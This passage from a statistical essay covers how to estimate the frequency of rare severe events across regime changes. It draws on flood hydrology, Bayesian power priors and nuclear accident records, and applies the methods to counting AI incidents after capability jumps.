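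The two methods generally agreed to within 5% for 10-year floods. For 200-year floods, separate curves gave estimates more than 5% higher than a single curve in 57% of the watersheds, often 50% to 150% higher. On the Gallatin River in Montana, a flow of 300 cubic metres per second had a return period of about 70 years with separate curves and over 500 years with a single one.

The flood types have different tails for physical reasons. Snow can melt only as fast as the available sunlight allows, so snowmelt floods tend to have an upper limit. Rainfall floods have heavier tails, and the largest in the region are about four times the size of the largest snowmelt floods. But snowmelt dominates the upper tail on the Gallatin, which drains high ground, while rainfall dominates it on the lower Chiwawa River in Washington State. Regional averages therefore don't reliably show which type matters most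 on a particular river.

The two methods disagree, but the study can't show directly which is right, because about 40 years of data are too few to check an estimate of a 200-year flood. Each curve was fitted to only 20 to 41 floods, and Yu and colleagues advise against using the results for practical decisions. There is good reason to prefer the separate curves where the flood types clearly differ, but the exact size of the gap between the two methods' estimates is uncertain.

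The researchers also left out any type with fewer than 20 floods at a site. They acknowledge that this could exclude a rare type that produces unusually large floods. In the invented example, type B would produce about four events in 40 years, so this rule would exclude it even though it causes most of the largest events.

### Why is the single curve sometimes too high?

In 46 of the 308 watersheds, the single curve instead gave a 200-year flood more than 5% larger than the separate curves did. In these watersheds, the single curve generally had a larger shape parameter ξ, and therefore a heavier tail, than the curve for any individual type.

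Mixing two populations can create skewness, or lopsidedness, that neither has by itself. Hydrologists call this effect skew separation. Hirschboeck illustrates it with two symmetrical bell curves, one with a mean and standard deviation of 1 and the other with both equal to 2. A mixture that takes two thirds of its events from the wider curve has a skewness of about 0.33. The wider curve also has the higher mean, so it stretches the mixture to the right.

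The same thing can happen to ξ. Suppose one type of flood exceeds a threshold ten times a year, by 1 unit on average, and another exceeds it once a year, by 5 units on average. Both have exponential tails, so ξ is zero for each. Fitting a generalised Pareto curve to a large combined sample, by the method Yu and colleagues used, gives a ξ of about 0.28. The many small exceedances and the few much larger ones together resemble a sample from a heavy-tailed distribution.

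This single curve underestimates how often floods of some sizes occur and overestimates how often others do. It gives floods 20 units above the threshold a return period of about 83 years, when the true figure is 55. For floods 40 units above, it gives about 750 years, when the true figure is about 3,000.

Far enough into the tail, a single curve underestimates the frequency if at least one type has a larger ξ than the curve does, and overestimates it if every type has a smaller ξ. This agrees with what Yu and colleagues found. In the watersheds where separate curves gave higher estimates, the single curve had a smaller ξ than at least one of the types.

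Some of the 46 reversals may result from the choice of curve. When the researchers repeated the analysis with the log-Pearson type III distribution, the standard curve for US floods, the number of reversals fell to 17, and the share of watersheds where separate curves gave higher estimates rose from 57% to 74%. With either distribution, the single curve underestimated more often than it overestimated. But it didn't underestimate in every case, so adding a safety margin to a single curve would make some estimates worse.

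### When does separation change little?

Barth and colleagues found smaller effects at 43 gauges in the western United States, each with at least 50 years of data. They separated floods caused by atmospheric rivers (long bands of moist air) from all others. The separate and single methods gave similar curves at 34 gauges but differed notably in the upper tail at the other nine.

That is about 20% of the sites, while Yu and colleagues found a difference of more than 5% at over 70% of their sites. Several differences between the studies could explain this. Barth and colleagues used only two groups, which left snowmelt floods in the same group as other rainfall floods. They also had longer records and combined the groups with weights. Finally, they compared whole curves, while Yu and colleagues counted any difference above 5% in the 200-year flood. Neither study shows how much each of these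 choices matters.

Barth and colleagues also found that separating the floods by type tended to widen the confidence intervals in both tails, mainly because each curve was fitted to fewer floods. The share of floods caused by atmospheric rivers was uncertain too. At most of their sites, separating the floods gave nearly the same estimate as pooling them, but with less precision. Experiments with simulated floods have also found cases where pooling the types is good enough.

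It can be hard to know in advance whether populations are worth separating. On the Elkhorn, the engineers saw no clear need to do so until March 2019, when rain on a record snowpack over deeply frozen ground caused the flood that ruled out a single curve. Christensen and Hayes report that an expert advised keeping this flood in the analysis because it gave essential information about what could happen in the basin. The earlier record had shown little sign of a problem, so a good fit to past events is weak evidence that they all belong to one population.

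At Glendive on the Yellowstone River, fitting separate curves to flows with and without ice jams made almost no difference, although the engineers had expected the jams to require it. Nearly all of the highest yearly flows came between May and July, when there was no ice, so the record of yearly peaks was already close to a single population.

The result would probably have been different if the engineers had measured floods by water level instead of flow. At least three floods have come close to overtopping the town's levee. The engineers therefore also analysed water levels, and used the results together with the ice-season flow curve to calibrate their model of the river.

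For AI incidents too, the measure of harm could determine whether a record needs separate curves or only one. If an analyst ranks incidents by financial loss, fraud and cyberattacks may dominate the tail, and a vehicle crash that kills several people may rank low. If the analyst ranks them by deaths, the crash may be among the largest events, and most frauds will drop out.

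## When is a single-population estimate better, and what lies between the two?

Separating the regimes in a record removes bias but makes the estimate less precise. Whether it reduces the total error depends on how much the rate has changed, how long the new regime has lasted and how rare the incidents are.

### The trade-off between bias and variance

Suppose that severe incidents occurred at a true rate λ₁ over an exposure E₁ before a capability jump, and have occurred at a true rate λ₂ over an exposure E₂ since. The analyst wants to know λ₂. The separate estimate divides the new incidents by the new exposure. It is unbiased, meaning that it would be right on average over many repetitions, but any single estimate can be far off. A Poisson count has a variance equal to its mean, so

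variance of the separate estimate = λ₂/E₂

The pooled estimate divides all the incidents by all the exposure. Its average lies between the two rates, which gives

bias of the pooled estimate = w(λ₁ − λ₂), where w = E₁/(E₁ + E₂)

variance of the pooled estimate = (λ₁E₁ + λ₂E₂)/(E₁ + E₂)²

Statisticians usually compare such estimates by their mean squared error, which is the squared bias plus the variance.

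The invented record from earlier had four severe incidents in the nine years before a jump and two in the year after it, with constant exposure. If the true old rate was 0.5 a year, the separate estimate has a mean squared error of λ₂, and the pooled estimate has one of

0.81(λ₂ − 0.5)² + (4.5 + λ₂)/100

If the jump changed nothing, the pooled error is 0.05 and the separate error is 0.5. The two errors are equal when λ₂ is about 2.1, so pooling has the smaller error until the true rate has risen about fourfold. The record's estimate of λ₂ is 2, which is too close to 2.1 to help much in choosing between the methods.

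The break-even point falls as the new regime gets older:

| Time since the jump | New rate at which the errors are equal | Rise from 0.5 a year |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 5.2 | 10 times |
| 1 year | 2.1 | 4 times |
| 3 years | 1.3 | 2.6 times |
| 9 years | 1.0 | 2.1 times |

The choice also depends on how common the incidents are. If the old rate had been 5 a year instead of 0.5, the separate estimate would be better after one year of new data if the rate had risen by at least about 60%. An analyst could therefore reasonably pool the severe incidents in a record from before and after the jump but make separate estimates for the minor ones, even if the jump multiplied both rates by the same amount.

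### When underestimates cost more

Mean squared error penalizes underestimates and overestimates of the same size equally. This is a serious weakness when the rate has risen, because the pooled estimate then errs almost entirely on the low side. At the break-even rate of 2.1 incidents a year, the pooled estimate averages 0.66, less than a third of the true rate, and is practically certain to be too low. The separate estimate is correct on average, although it is too low about 65% of the time and has a 12% chance of being zero.

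Underestimating severe harm may well be worse than overestimating it. *Extreme Value Statistics for Analysing Simulated Environmental Extremes* (Elsom and Pawley, 2023) describes a forecasting contest that penalised underestimates more heavily. Teams had to estimate the level that a simulated environmental variable exceeds once in 200 years. Beyond a small margin, the penalty was 0.9 per unit of underestimation and 0.1 per unit of overestimation. The reasoning was that people can die if flood defences are built too low, whereas building them too high wastes money.

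The same nine-to-one ratio greatly lowers the break-even point in the invented example. If squared errors count nine times as much when the estimate is too low, pooling loses its advantage once the new rate passes 1.3, which is 2.6 times the old rate instead of four times. If the penalty is proportional to the error, as in the contest, the break-even rate is 1.7 when errors in both directions count equally. With the nine-to-one ratio, it falls to about 0.95, almost double the old rate.

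An analyst can also fit the model first and then report a figure above the central estimate, to allow for underestimates being worse than overestimates. Another entry in the contest, *An utopic adventure in the modelling of conditional univariate and multivariate extremes* (2023), averaged the penalty over the plausible values of its model's parameters. The average penalty was lowest at an estimate of 198, higher than the same model's estimate without the unequal penalties. The true value was 196.6. This adjustment allows for uncertainty included in the model, but it can't correct for a bias that the model leaves out. A pooled model assumes that the rate never changed, so even its upper estimates can be too low after a large jump.

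### Tests on simulated records

Simulations can show which method is more accurate, because the researchers set the true frequencies. Awasthi and Archfield (2025), in *Flood Typing and Mixed Population Study*, generated artificial flood records from two populations and compared five ways of estimating flood frequencies. One was the single-population model in current use. The other four were a mixture distribution (a weighted average of two curves), a method based on the mixture's moments, local polynomial regression, and a Monte Carlo model.

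| Case | Means of the two populations | Variances | Best method |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | Similar | Low | Single population |
| b | Different | High | Mixture distribution |
| c | Different | Low | Mixture distribution |
| d | Similar | High | Mixture distribution |

The first three cases agree with the algebra above, in which pooling is better only when the populations are close. The fourth shows that two populations with similar averages may still need separate treatment. Awasthi and Archfield report which method did better but not the size of the errors. Their summary describes case a as having "high variance", which contradicts their definition of it, so the contrast between a and d is less certain than the other results.

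Climate researchers face the same choice with places instead of periods. A single location rarely has enough years of data to estimate its 100-year rainfall precisely, so they often add data from neighbouring locations. Zanger, Bücher and colleagues (2023) tested a selective version of this approach in *Regional Pooling in Extreme Event Attribution Studies*. They simulated 75 years of yearly rainfall maxima at 16 locations, compared each statistically with the location of interest, and pooled only those that showed no significant difference.

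In 224 of the scenarios, seven of the 16 locations truly differed from the one of interest. Selective pooling gave a smaller mean squared error than using the location of interest alone in almost all of these scenarios. Pooling all 16 locations did slightly better than selective pooling in some scenarios but much worse in others. The strictness of the test also mattered, because a test that rejects locations more readily leaves a smaller pool, which reduces bias but increases variance.

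Zanger and colleagues then applied the method to the rainfall behind the July 2021 floods in western Europe. Pooling all 16 grid cells gave an estimate of 58.4 mm for the 100-year daily rainfall. Leaving out one unusual cell lowered the estimate to 52.7 mm, while using only the cell of interest gave 54.4 mm. One bad match can therefore change the estimate more than all the others together. Zanger and colleagues stress that failing to find a difference between two locations is not evidence that they are alike, and they advise giving expert reasons for excluding a location more weight than a test that finds no difference. This matters even more for severe AI incidents, where a test may have only two or three new events to work with.

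### Partial pooling

An analyst doesn't have to choose between full weight and no weight for the old data. The standard way to give them some weight is the gamma–Poisson model. It begins with a prior, a probability distribution that describes what the analyst believes about the rate before seeing the new data. A gamma prior with parameters s and t carries as much information as s events in t years. If n events then occur over a new exposure E, the updated estimate is

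(s + n)/(t + E)

This is an average of the prior rate s/t and the new rate n/E, weighted by t and E, so a long new record outweighs the prior.

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) uses this model in a training example about reactors that lose their outside power supply. Its prior, drawn from a wider study of such events, is equivalent to 1.58 events in 43.96 years of reactor operation, or 0.036 a year. One plant has one event in 9.2 years, which alone would give a rate of 0.109 a year. Adding the events and the years together gives 2.58 events in 53.16 years, or about 0.049 a year. The single event raises the estimate by about a third, whereas the plant's own record alone would have tripled it.

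A prior can come directly from the old regime. The power prior, which Ibrahim and Chen introduced in 2000, raises the likelihood of the old data to a power a between 0 and 1. The likelihood is the probability of the data as a function of the rate. For four incidents in nine years it is proportional to λ⁴e^(−9λ), and raising it to the power a gives λ^(4a)e^(−9aλ), which is the likelihood of 4a incidents in 9a years. This agrees with the general rule in Chen, Santos and colleagues (2026), in *From priors to performance*, that the weighted old data are worth roughly a times their original sample size. Adding the two incidents from the new year gives

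estimate = (2 + 4a)/(1 + 9a)

| Weight a | Old record counts as | Incidents per year | 95% range | Chance of at least one next year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | nothing | 2.0 | 0.24 to 5.6 | 75% |
| 0.1 | 0.4 incidents in 0.9 years | 1.26 | 0.20 to 3.3 | 64% |
| 0.5 | 2 incidents in 4.5 years | 0.73 | 0.20 to 1.6 | 49% |
| 1 | 4 incidents in 9 years | 0.60 | 0.22 to 1.2 | 44% |

Most of the change comes from the first tenth of the weight, because a tenth of nine years is almost as much exposure as the whole new regime. The last column averages over all plausible rates instead of using only the central estimate, so the chance with no old data is 75% here, compared with 86% in the simpler calculation.

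The results also depend on what the analyst assumed before seeing any data. The table uses a prior proportional to 1/λ, which adds nothing to the counts. The Jeffreys prior, another common choice, adds half an incident, which raises the estimate from 2.0 to 2.5 when a is 0, but only from 0.60 to 0.65 when a is 1.

Partial pooling can have a smaller error than either full pooling or no pooling. The next table gives the mean squared error for different true values of the new rate, with the old rate at 0.5 and the weight fixed in advance.

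| True new rate | Separate (a = 0) | Partial (a = 0.1) | Pooled (a = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.15 | 0.05 |
| 1 | 1.0 | 0.35 | 0.26 |
| 2 | 2.0 | 1.1 | 1.9 |
| 4 | 4.0 | 3.9 | 10.0 |

When full pooling and full separation have about the same error, a weight of 0.1 cuts that error by almost half. This weighting beats the separate estimate until the rate has risen about eightfold, and it limits the error if the rate has risen further. But its estimates are still biased low after a jump. If squared underestimates count nine times as much as squared overestimates, the separate estimate is better once the rate has risen about 3.8-fold.

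If the harm from an error grows in proportion to its size, and underestimating the rate is nine times as harmful as overestimating it by the same amount, the best figure to report is the 90th percentile of the plausible rates. In the invented record, this is about 3.9 incidents a year with no old data, 2.4 with the old data given a weight of 0.1, and 0.93 with full pooling. The fully pooled figure is less than half the rate observed in the new year, even though it allows for the greater harm of underestimating.

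### How much weight should the old data get?

The weight that minimises the mean squared error follows from the same algebra:

a = λ₂/(λ₁ + E₁(λ₂ − λ₁)²), or 1 if this is larger than 1

With nine old years at 0.5 incidents a year, the best weight is about 0.36 if the rate has doubled and 0.10 if it has quadrupled. An analyst can't simply calculate a, because the formula requires λ₂, which is unknown. But the analyst can use the formula to replace the vague question of how relevant the old years are with the more concrete question of how much the rate is likely to have jumped.

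Reznik (2026), in *The Optimal Discounting Parameter of the Power Prior under Predictive Log-Loss*, derives a similar rule for a different goal, which is to assign high probability to the new data before seeing them. For a model with d parameters and N₀ old observations, the best weight is

a = d/(2N₀D + d)

D measures how different the old and new distributions are, and is zero if they are identical. If each year counts as one observation and the yearly rate rises from 0.5 to 2, D is about 0.81 and the best weight is 0.064. The weight is a rough estimate because the rule assumes much larger samples, but it is close to the 0.10 from the other formula.

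Lengthening the old record eventually stops helping. The borrowed information, a × N₀, cannot exceed d/(2D) observations, or about 0.6 years in this example, even if the old record covers a century. If the rate had only doubled, the limit would be about 3.3 years. Reznik also finds that the exact weight matters little near the optimum, so a rough estimate of D is enough in practice.

Reznik's other practical result is that discounting all the old data works better than keeping a few years at full weight and discarding the rest. This result assumes the old data all come from one regime, which AI records usually don't. Incidents involving the previous generation of models are probably more relevant than those from five years earlier. Chen and colleagues describe how the power prior can give each period its own weight, and they cite guidance from the US Food and Drug Administration that allows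 for "down-weighting of earlier data relative to contemporaneous data" in clinical trials.

*Optimal Priors for the Discounting Parameter of the Normalized Power Prior* (Shen, Carvalho and colleagues, 2023) lists several methods for using the data to choose the weight, a. One picks the value that makes the new data most probable, while others use a test or a measure of how well the old and new data agree. With so few events, the first method can barely distinguish between weights. In the invented record, the probability of two incidents in the new year is 5.8% if a is 0.1 and 6.6% if a is either 0.4 or 1, but the estimated rates for these weights range from 0.6 to 1.26.

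More events from the same two regimes would not fully solve this problem. The normalised power prior treats the weight *a* as unknown, gives it a prior and updates that prior from the data. Pawel, Aust and colleagues applied this method to two drug trials with almost identical results in *Normalized power priors always discount historical data* (2022), and the distribution of *a* barely changed from its prior. They proved that if every weight is equally likely at first, even perfect agreement between two very large data sets raises the average weight only from 0.5 to about 0.6. They suggest that this is because two data sets provide only one comparison, however many observations each contains.

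Disagreement between the data sets has a much stronger effect on the learned weight. Shen and colleagues proved that if two data sets differ by any fixed amount, the weight shrinks to zero as both grow. Reznik argues that this is correct, because an enormous record can still contribute useful information at a tiny weight. Failing to pool matching data fully, however, does lose useful information.

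A mixture prior responds more sharply to surprises. It splits the probability between the old record being relevant and a vague prior that allows a wide range of rates. Suppose an analyst gives half the probability to the full old record and half to an exponential prior with a mean of two incidents a year. If the new year has no incidents, the probability on the old record rises to 66%. Two incidents lower it to 31% and give an estimate of about 1.6 a year, while six lower it to 0.2%, so the old record has almost no effect on the estimate. The result also depends on the vague prior's mean. If it were ten incidents a year, two incidents would leave 47% on the old record, because a prior spread over very high rates makes a count of two less likely.

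Pawel and colleagues mention fixing the weight using outside knowledge of how similar the data sets are. This is probably the most defensible choice for severe AI incidents, provided the analyst sets a range of weights before looking at the new count and reports the estimate for each. In the invented example, raising the weight from 0.05 to 0.4 lowers the estimate from about 1.5 to 0.8 incidents a year. This wide range shows how much the estimate depends on a judgement about the jump.

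### Sharing the tail index but not the rate

A jump may change how often incidents occur without changing how quickly they become rarer with size. The analyst can then estimate the rate from the new regime alone and the tail index α from all the regimes together:

frequency above size x = λ₂ × (x/u)^(−α)

This uses the old data where they are most valuable, because estimating a tail index takes many more events than estimating a rough rate. Suppose the new regime has two incidents a year above the threshold u and the true index is 1.4. Incidents ten times larger than u then occur about 0.08 times a year, or once every 13 years. Estimating the index from only the two new incidents gives a standard error of about 1.0. The estimated frequency of the larger incidents then differs by a factor of almost 100 between an index one standard error below the true value and one standard error above it.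 With 100 incidents from all regimes, the factor is about 1.9.

In *Optimal pooling and distributed inference for the tail index and extreme quantiles*, Daouia, Padoan and Stupfler (2021) estimate 1/α in each sample and take a weighted average. If the samples are independent and have the same α, the weights that minimise the variance are proportional to the number of exceedances in each sample. They also derive weights that allow for bias when the tails are not exactly Pareto.

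Their tests distinguish between two meanings of "the same tail". Two samples can have the same tail index even if one consistently produces larger extremes, or they can have nearly identical extremes at every high level. Sharing α while keeping the rates separate requires only the same tail index. But the theory assumes many exceedances in every sample, so the tests can't confirm from two new incidents that the index is unchanged.

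Flood hydrologists have for decades shared information across sites about the shape of flood distributions. In the index-flood method, which dates from 1960, sites in a region share one curve but each has its own scale. US federal guidance has also long combined the skewness at a single gauge with a regional value, as England and colleagues recount in their history of the guidance. Each value's weight is inversely proportional to its mean squared error.

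*Methods for estimating regional skewness of annual peak flows* (Veilleux and Wagner, 2021) gives a regional skewness estimate for parts of New York and Pennsylvania that is as informative as 68 years of record at a gauge, compared with 17 years for the older national map. At a gauge with 17 years of its own data and an error similar to the map's, the new regional estimate would get about 73% of the weight in a combined estimate.

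The best weight depends on what the analyst wants to estimate. According to *Log-Pearson Type 3 Distribution and Its Application in Flood Frequency Analysis. III* (2009), the standard weights give the most accurate estimate of skewness but generally not the most accurate estimates of large floods. The same weights are best for both only when the true skewness at the site is zero. Similarly, the weights that give the best estimate of α for AI incidents may not give the best estimate of how often incidents a hundred times larger than the threshold occur.

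Statistical models can also hold the tail index constant while letting the frequency of extremes change over time. The curve that describes this frequency is called the scedasis function. *Predicting hazards of climate extremes* (2025) applies such a model to disaster losses and deaths. It finds strong evidence that the frequency of extremes changed in both series, with extreme losses becoming less common. The model assumes a constant tail index, so this result doesn't show that severity stayed the same.

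These models also have difficulty when some extremes are only partly observed. *Censored Heteroscedastic Extremes* (2026) shows that in one such case the data determine only the product of two curves, one for the events and one for the process that hides part of them. Incomplete reporting of AI incidents can hide a real change in the same way.

The main danger in sharing the index is that a new kind of incident with a heavier tail would barely affect it at first. If the old incidents have an index of 1.4 and the new ones 0.9, a shared index close to 1.4 would make incidents ten times larger than the threshold seem about 3 times rarer than they are, and those a hundred times larger 10 times rarer, even if the estimated rate were exactly right. Sharing the index is therefore safest when the jump has mainly increased the number of familiar incidents. When new systems can cause harm in ways that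 earlier ones could not, the analyst should also report results for a smaller α, even if there are too few new incidents to estimate it.

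## Can a short record show that the regime has changed?

With only a handful of severe incidents, a test for a change in the incident rate usually misses even a fourfold rise. Such a test is therefore an unreliable way to choose an estimator, because the weight that old incidents deserve depends on how much the rate has changed since they happened.

### Testing one rate against another

The exact test for two Poisson rates starts from the total number of incidents and looks at how they divide between the two periods. If the rate never changed, each incident falls in the later period with a probability equal to that period's share of the exposure:

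q = E₂/(E₁ + E₂)

The later count then follows a binomial distribution, like the number of heads in repeated tosses of a coin that lands heads with probability q. The one-sided p-value is the chance of a later count at least as high as the observed count if the rate stayed the same.

The invented record has four incidents in the nine years before the jump and two in the year after it, so q is 0.1. The chance that two or more of the six fall in the last year is

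1 − 0.9⁶ − 6 × 0.1 × 0.9⁵ = 0.11

This change is not significant at the usual 5% level, although the estimated rate rose 4.5-fold, from 0.44 to 2 incidents a year. A third incident in the new year would lower the p-value to 0.026, so counting or excluding one disputed report could determine whether the change is significant. The result depends just as much on exposure. If use of the systems had quadrupled at the jump, q would be 4/13 and the p-value would be 0.60.

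The same binomial distribution gives an interval for the ratio of the new rate to the old one. For the invented record, the 95% interval runs from 0.41 to 31, so the six incidents are compatible with the rate having fallen by more than half, stayed the same or risen thirtyfold.

### Why failing to find a change proves little

A test's power is the probability that it detects a change of a given size. The next table gives the power of the two-rate test at the 5% level, for an old rate of 0.5 a year over nine years. The first row gives the false-alarm rate, which is below 5% because counts are whole numbers and rarely allow a cutoff at exactly 5%.

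| True change in the rate | Detected after 1 year | Detected after 3 years |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2% | 2% |
| Doubled | 7% | 15% |
| Rose fourfold | 29% | 60% |
| Rose eightfold | 71% | 97% |

After one year, the test fails to detect a doubling of the rate 93% of the time. A non-significant result therefore provides almost no evidence about whether the rate has doubled, and only a little about whether it has quadrupled.

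This makes it risky to pool the old and new data whenever the test finds no difference. If the rate had risen from 0.5 to 2 a year, an analyst following that rule would pool the data 71% of the time, and so would usually get an estimate that is far too low. It is more honest to report the interval for the ratio, because its width shows how large a change the test could have missed.

Even with equal exposure before and after the jump, an analyst needs roughly 55 incidents in total for an 80% chance of detecting a doubling of the incident rate, and few records of severe events of any kind contain that many.

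Rose and Sweeting (2018), in *Severe Nuclear Accidents and Learning Effects*, examined whether reactor operators had learned from experience. They counted only four core melts at power reactors in 14,766 reactor-years, which is too few to reveal a trend. The estimated rate was one per 3,700 reactor-years, with a 95% interval from one in 1,442 to one in 13,548. They added less serious accidents to gain statistical power, but the result then depended on which list of accidents they used. A newspaper's list of 16 events showed no clear learning after the first 500 or so reactor-years. A list of 99 events showed the rate falling from 0.01 per reactor-year in 1963 to 0.004 in 2010.

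### Choosing the break date after seeing the data

The two-rate test assumes the analyst knew the date of the jump in advance. An analyst who scans the record for the most striking break and then tests it will find "significant" changes too often.

Suppose six incidents occur at random over ten years at a constant rate. If the analyst chooses one year-end beforehand, the test falsely finds a rise at most 4.7% of the time. If the analyst tries all nine year-ends and keeps the smallest p-value, the chance of falsely finding a rise is 8.7%, and the chance of falsely finding either a rise or a fall is about 17%. Searching for the best date produces false alarms more often in records with more incidents and more candidate dates.

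In *Multiple Outlier Detection in Samples with Exponential & Pareto Tails*, Wheatley and Sornette (2015) warn of the same error in a related setting, where an analyst repeats an outlier test at many thresholds. For samples of 10 to 100, they suggest a rough rule of requiring a run of consecutive rejections a tenth as long as the sample, instead of trusting the single best result.

The cleanest way to choose a break date is to take it from outside information, such as the release date of a new model, before looking at the incident counts. If that is impossible, the analyst can scatter the incidents at random over the same exposure thousands of times, run the full search for a break date on each artificial record, and count how often the best break is at least as strong as the one found in the real record.

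### Did nuclear accidents become rarer after Chernobyl?

Nuclear power has a longer record than AI and a well-documented history of reform. In *Of Disasters and Dragon Kings*, Wheatley, Sovacool and Sornette analysed nuclear accidents that cost at least $20 million in 2013 dollars. The cost includes property damage, clean-up and lost production, plus $6 million for each death.

They modelled the yearly count as a Poisson variable whose rate per reactor rises or falls by a constant percentage each year. They compared fits using the Akaike information criterion (AIC), which adds a penalty of 2 for each parameter to a measure of misfit, so a lower value is better. A single trend from 1970 to 2014 had an AIC of 165, while separate trends before and after the Chernobyl accident of April 1986 had a combined AIC of 159. The rate fell before Chernobyl, but the further decline afterwards was not statistically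 significant.

Two trends use four parameters and one trend uses two, so the two figures imply that the misfit itself fell by 10. If the researchers had considered only the date of Chernobyl, an improvement that large would arise by chance about 0.7% of the time. But they had also refitted the trend from starting years between 1970 and 2000 and seen the estimate for 2014 begin to shift around 1985, so the data helped to suggest the date. A free choice among eight independent dates would raise the 0.7% to about 5%.

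There are good reasons, apart from the accident data, to expect that the accident rate changed after Chernobyl. Bizet and Lévêque (2016) point out in *The economic assessment of the risks of nuclear power accidents* that accidents affect safety standards, which is one of their reasons for rejecting the assumption that accidents are independent. A break in 1986 is therefore more credible than one in an arbitrary year.

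The AIC comparison is weaker evidence of a sudden drop, because it only compares a model with two steady trends to a model with one. A single steady trend would also fit badly if the rate had fallen quickly at first and then gradually levelled off. The record gives fairly good reason to think that the decline slowed, but less reason to think that the rate dropped abruptly in 1986.

### Did the accidents become more severe?

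The same researchers found a change in severity at a different date. They compared 44 accidents from before 1980 with 59 later ones. The median cost fell from $283 million to $77 million, but the later tail was much heavier, with an index near 0.55. At that index, about 12% of accidents above $20 million exceed $1 billion, and 3% exceed $10 billion. The earlier tail appeared to fall off exponentially, which would make such losses far rarer.

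The researchers compared the two groups with the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which finds the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. The p-value was 0.015, which corresponds to a gap of about 30 percentage points for samples of this size. They again chose the break date from a plot of the data. If this was in effect a choice among four independent dates, the chance of a false alarm would have been about 6% instead of 1.5%.

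The test is also much better at detecting a shift in the middle of a distribution than a change in its tail, so it supports the fall in the median more than the rise in extreme losses. Figures in *Reassessing the safety of nuclear power* (Wheatley, Sovacool and Sornette, 2016) imply that the Three Mile Island accident of March 1979, which is in the earlier group, cost about $11 billion. An exponential curve with a median of $283 million would make a loss that large practically impossible. Counting Three Mile Island, at least one of the 44 earlier accidents exceeded $10 billion, as did at least two of the 59 later ones, Chernobyl and Fukushima. With so few events, shares of 2.3% and 3.4% are far too close to show a difference.

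Changes in reporting could explain part of the fall in the median. Wheatley and colleagues think it most plausible that the industry responded to Three Mile Island both by improving safety and by reporting more events. If operators began to report cheaper accidents that they would previously have left unreported, the median would fall even if safety had not changed.

The researchers also checked for a second change in severity after Chernobyl. They compared costs from 1980 to 1989 with costs from 1990 to 2014, got a p-value of 0.98, and concluded that the distribution had been very stable. That conclusion is too strong. If the 59 accidents split about evenly between the periods, the standard error on each period's tail index would be about 0.1. The test would then usually fail to detect a difference between true indices of 0.45 and 0.65, even though that difference would imply a fourfold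 change in the share of accidents above $20 billion.

Another claim divides accidents by size instead of date. Among 15 radiation releases above a chosen level, four formed a cluster far above the rest: Chernobyl, Three Mile Island, Fukushima and the 1957 accident at Kyshtym in the Soviet Union. A model with a separate population for the largest releases fitted better than a single exponential curve on the logarithmic scale (p = 0.04). The researchers call such events "dragon kings" and suggest that accidents run out of control beyond a certain point.

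The evidence for a separate population of dragon kings in the cost data was weaker, with p-values of about 0.09 to 0.11, but including them still matters a great deal. The loss with a 1% chance of being exceeded in a given year was $54 billion with the lowest accident rate and no dragon kings, and $332 billion with the highest rate and dragon kings included. Ayoub and Sornette (2022), in *Comprehensive empirical assessment of nuclear power risks*, later found a similar pattern in a much larger database of accident precursors, which makes the idea more credible than the original 15 releases could.

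### What later nuclear studies changed

The 2017 journal version of *Of Disasters and Dragon Kings* kept both main findings, the drop in the accident rate after Chernobyl and the heavier tail after Three Mile Island, but revised the forecasts. The 2015 working paper gave a 50% chance of an accident at least as costly as Fukushima within 50 years, and the journal version changed this to 60 to 150 years. That range may still be too narrow, since the researchers' plain-language summary, *Statistically assessing of the risks of commercial nuclear energy* (2016), puts the standard error of such estimates at about 50%.

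Wheatley and Sornette later turned to near misses, which are far more numerous than accidents. In *Analysis of precursor accidents in nuclear power* (2018), Wheatley, Kröger and colleagues added up the estimated probability that each near miss would have ended in core damage, then divided the total by the number of reactor-years. When they counted only actual accidents, they had five damaged cores in 15,000 reactor-years, or 3.3 per 10,000, with an interval from 1 to 10. Using near misses, they could follow the rate over time and found that the US rate fell about a hundredfold after Three Mile Island.

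This is stronger evidence of a change than the accident counts, but it depends on engineering models. Those models failed to capture 30% of the significant near misses in the United States between 2000 and 2010. The choice of break date also exaggerates the drop. The US regulator scored Three Mile Island as certain core damage, which Wheatley and colleagues say leads to overcounting. A break just after the accident puts the whole score in the earlier period. The same bias can arise whenever an analyst dates a new regime from the disaster that prompted the reforms.

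*Open Comprehensive Nuclear Events Database* (Wheatley, Kröger and colleagues, 2018), a companion paper on the database behind this work, describes its data on roughly 900 events as much higher in quality than the earlier cost data. It also says that counting core damage at experimental reactors is misleading. That criticism applies directly to the best-known estimate of how much Fukushima should have changed the perceived risk.

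### How much did Fukushima raise the estimated risk?

*How did Fukushima-Daiichi core meltdown change the probability of nuclear accidents?* (Escobar Rangel and Lévêque, 2012) fits four models to ten core melts between 1959 and 2011, counting the three damaged reactors at Fukushima as one accident. It estimates the rate with and without the data for 2011. The table converts these rates into expected core melts per year for a world fleet of 433 reactors.

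| Model | Without 2011 | With 2011 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant rate | 0.27 | 0.29 | up 8% |
| Constant rate, with a prior from engineering studies | 0.18 | 0.19 | up 8% |
| Steady yearly decline | 0.004 | 0.014 | 3.3 times as high |
| Recency-weighted | 0.019 | 0.85 | 44 times as high |

The paper's abstract puts the last change at a factor of ten, but its results table gives an increase of 43 times the original rate. The abstract of the journal version, Escobar Rangel and Lévêque's *How Fukushima Dai-ichi core meltdown changed the probability of nuclear accidents* (2014), gives no number, describing the increase only as greater than in the other models.

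Under a constant rate, Fukushima adds one accident to nine and about 3% to the reactor-years, so the estimate barely moves. The recency-weighted model, whose full name is the Poisson exponentially weighted moving average, gradually forgets the past. Leaving out a growth term, it updates two running totals each year:

accidents = ω × last year's total + this year's accidents

reactor-years = ω × last year's total + reactors now operating

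The estimated rate is the first total divided by the second. If ω is 1, every year counts equally and the model reduces to the gamma–Poisson model. A smaller ω discounts old data as a power prior does, except that the weight keeps shrinking as the data age and the analyst estimates ω from the record.

Escobar Rangel and Lévêque estimated ω at 0.814, which halves the weight of an accident every 3.4 years. By 2010, the nine accidents before Fukushima together counted as about 0.025 of an accident, because the most recent had happened in 1989. Fukushima raised the total about 41-fold, to 1.02, which accounts for nearly all of the reported jump. Under this model, almost any accident after two decades without one would have had the same effect, whatever its cause.

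Neither extreme is convincing. The constant-rate model implies between five and six core melts from 1990 to 2010, and about a 0.4% chance of none. The recency-weighted model implies a 57% chance of another core melt within a year of Fukushima, which looks far too high after a single accident in more than two decades.

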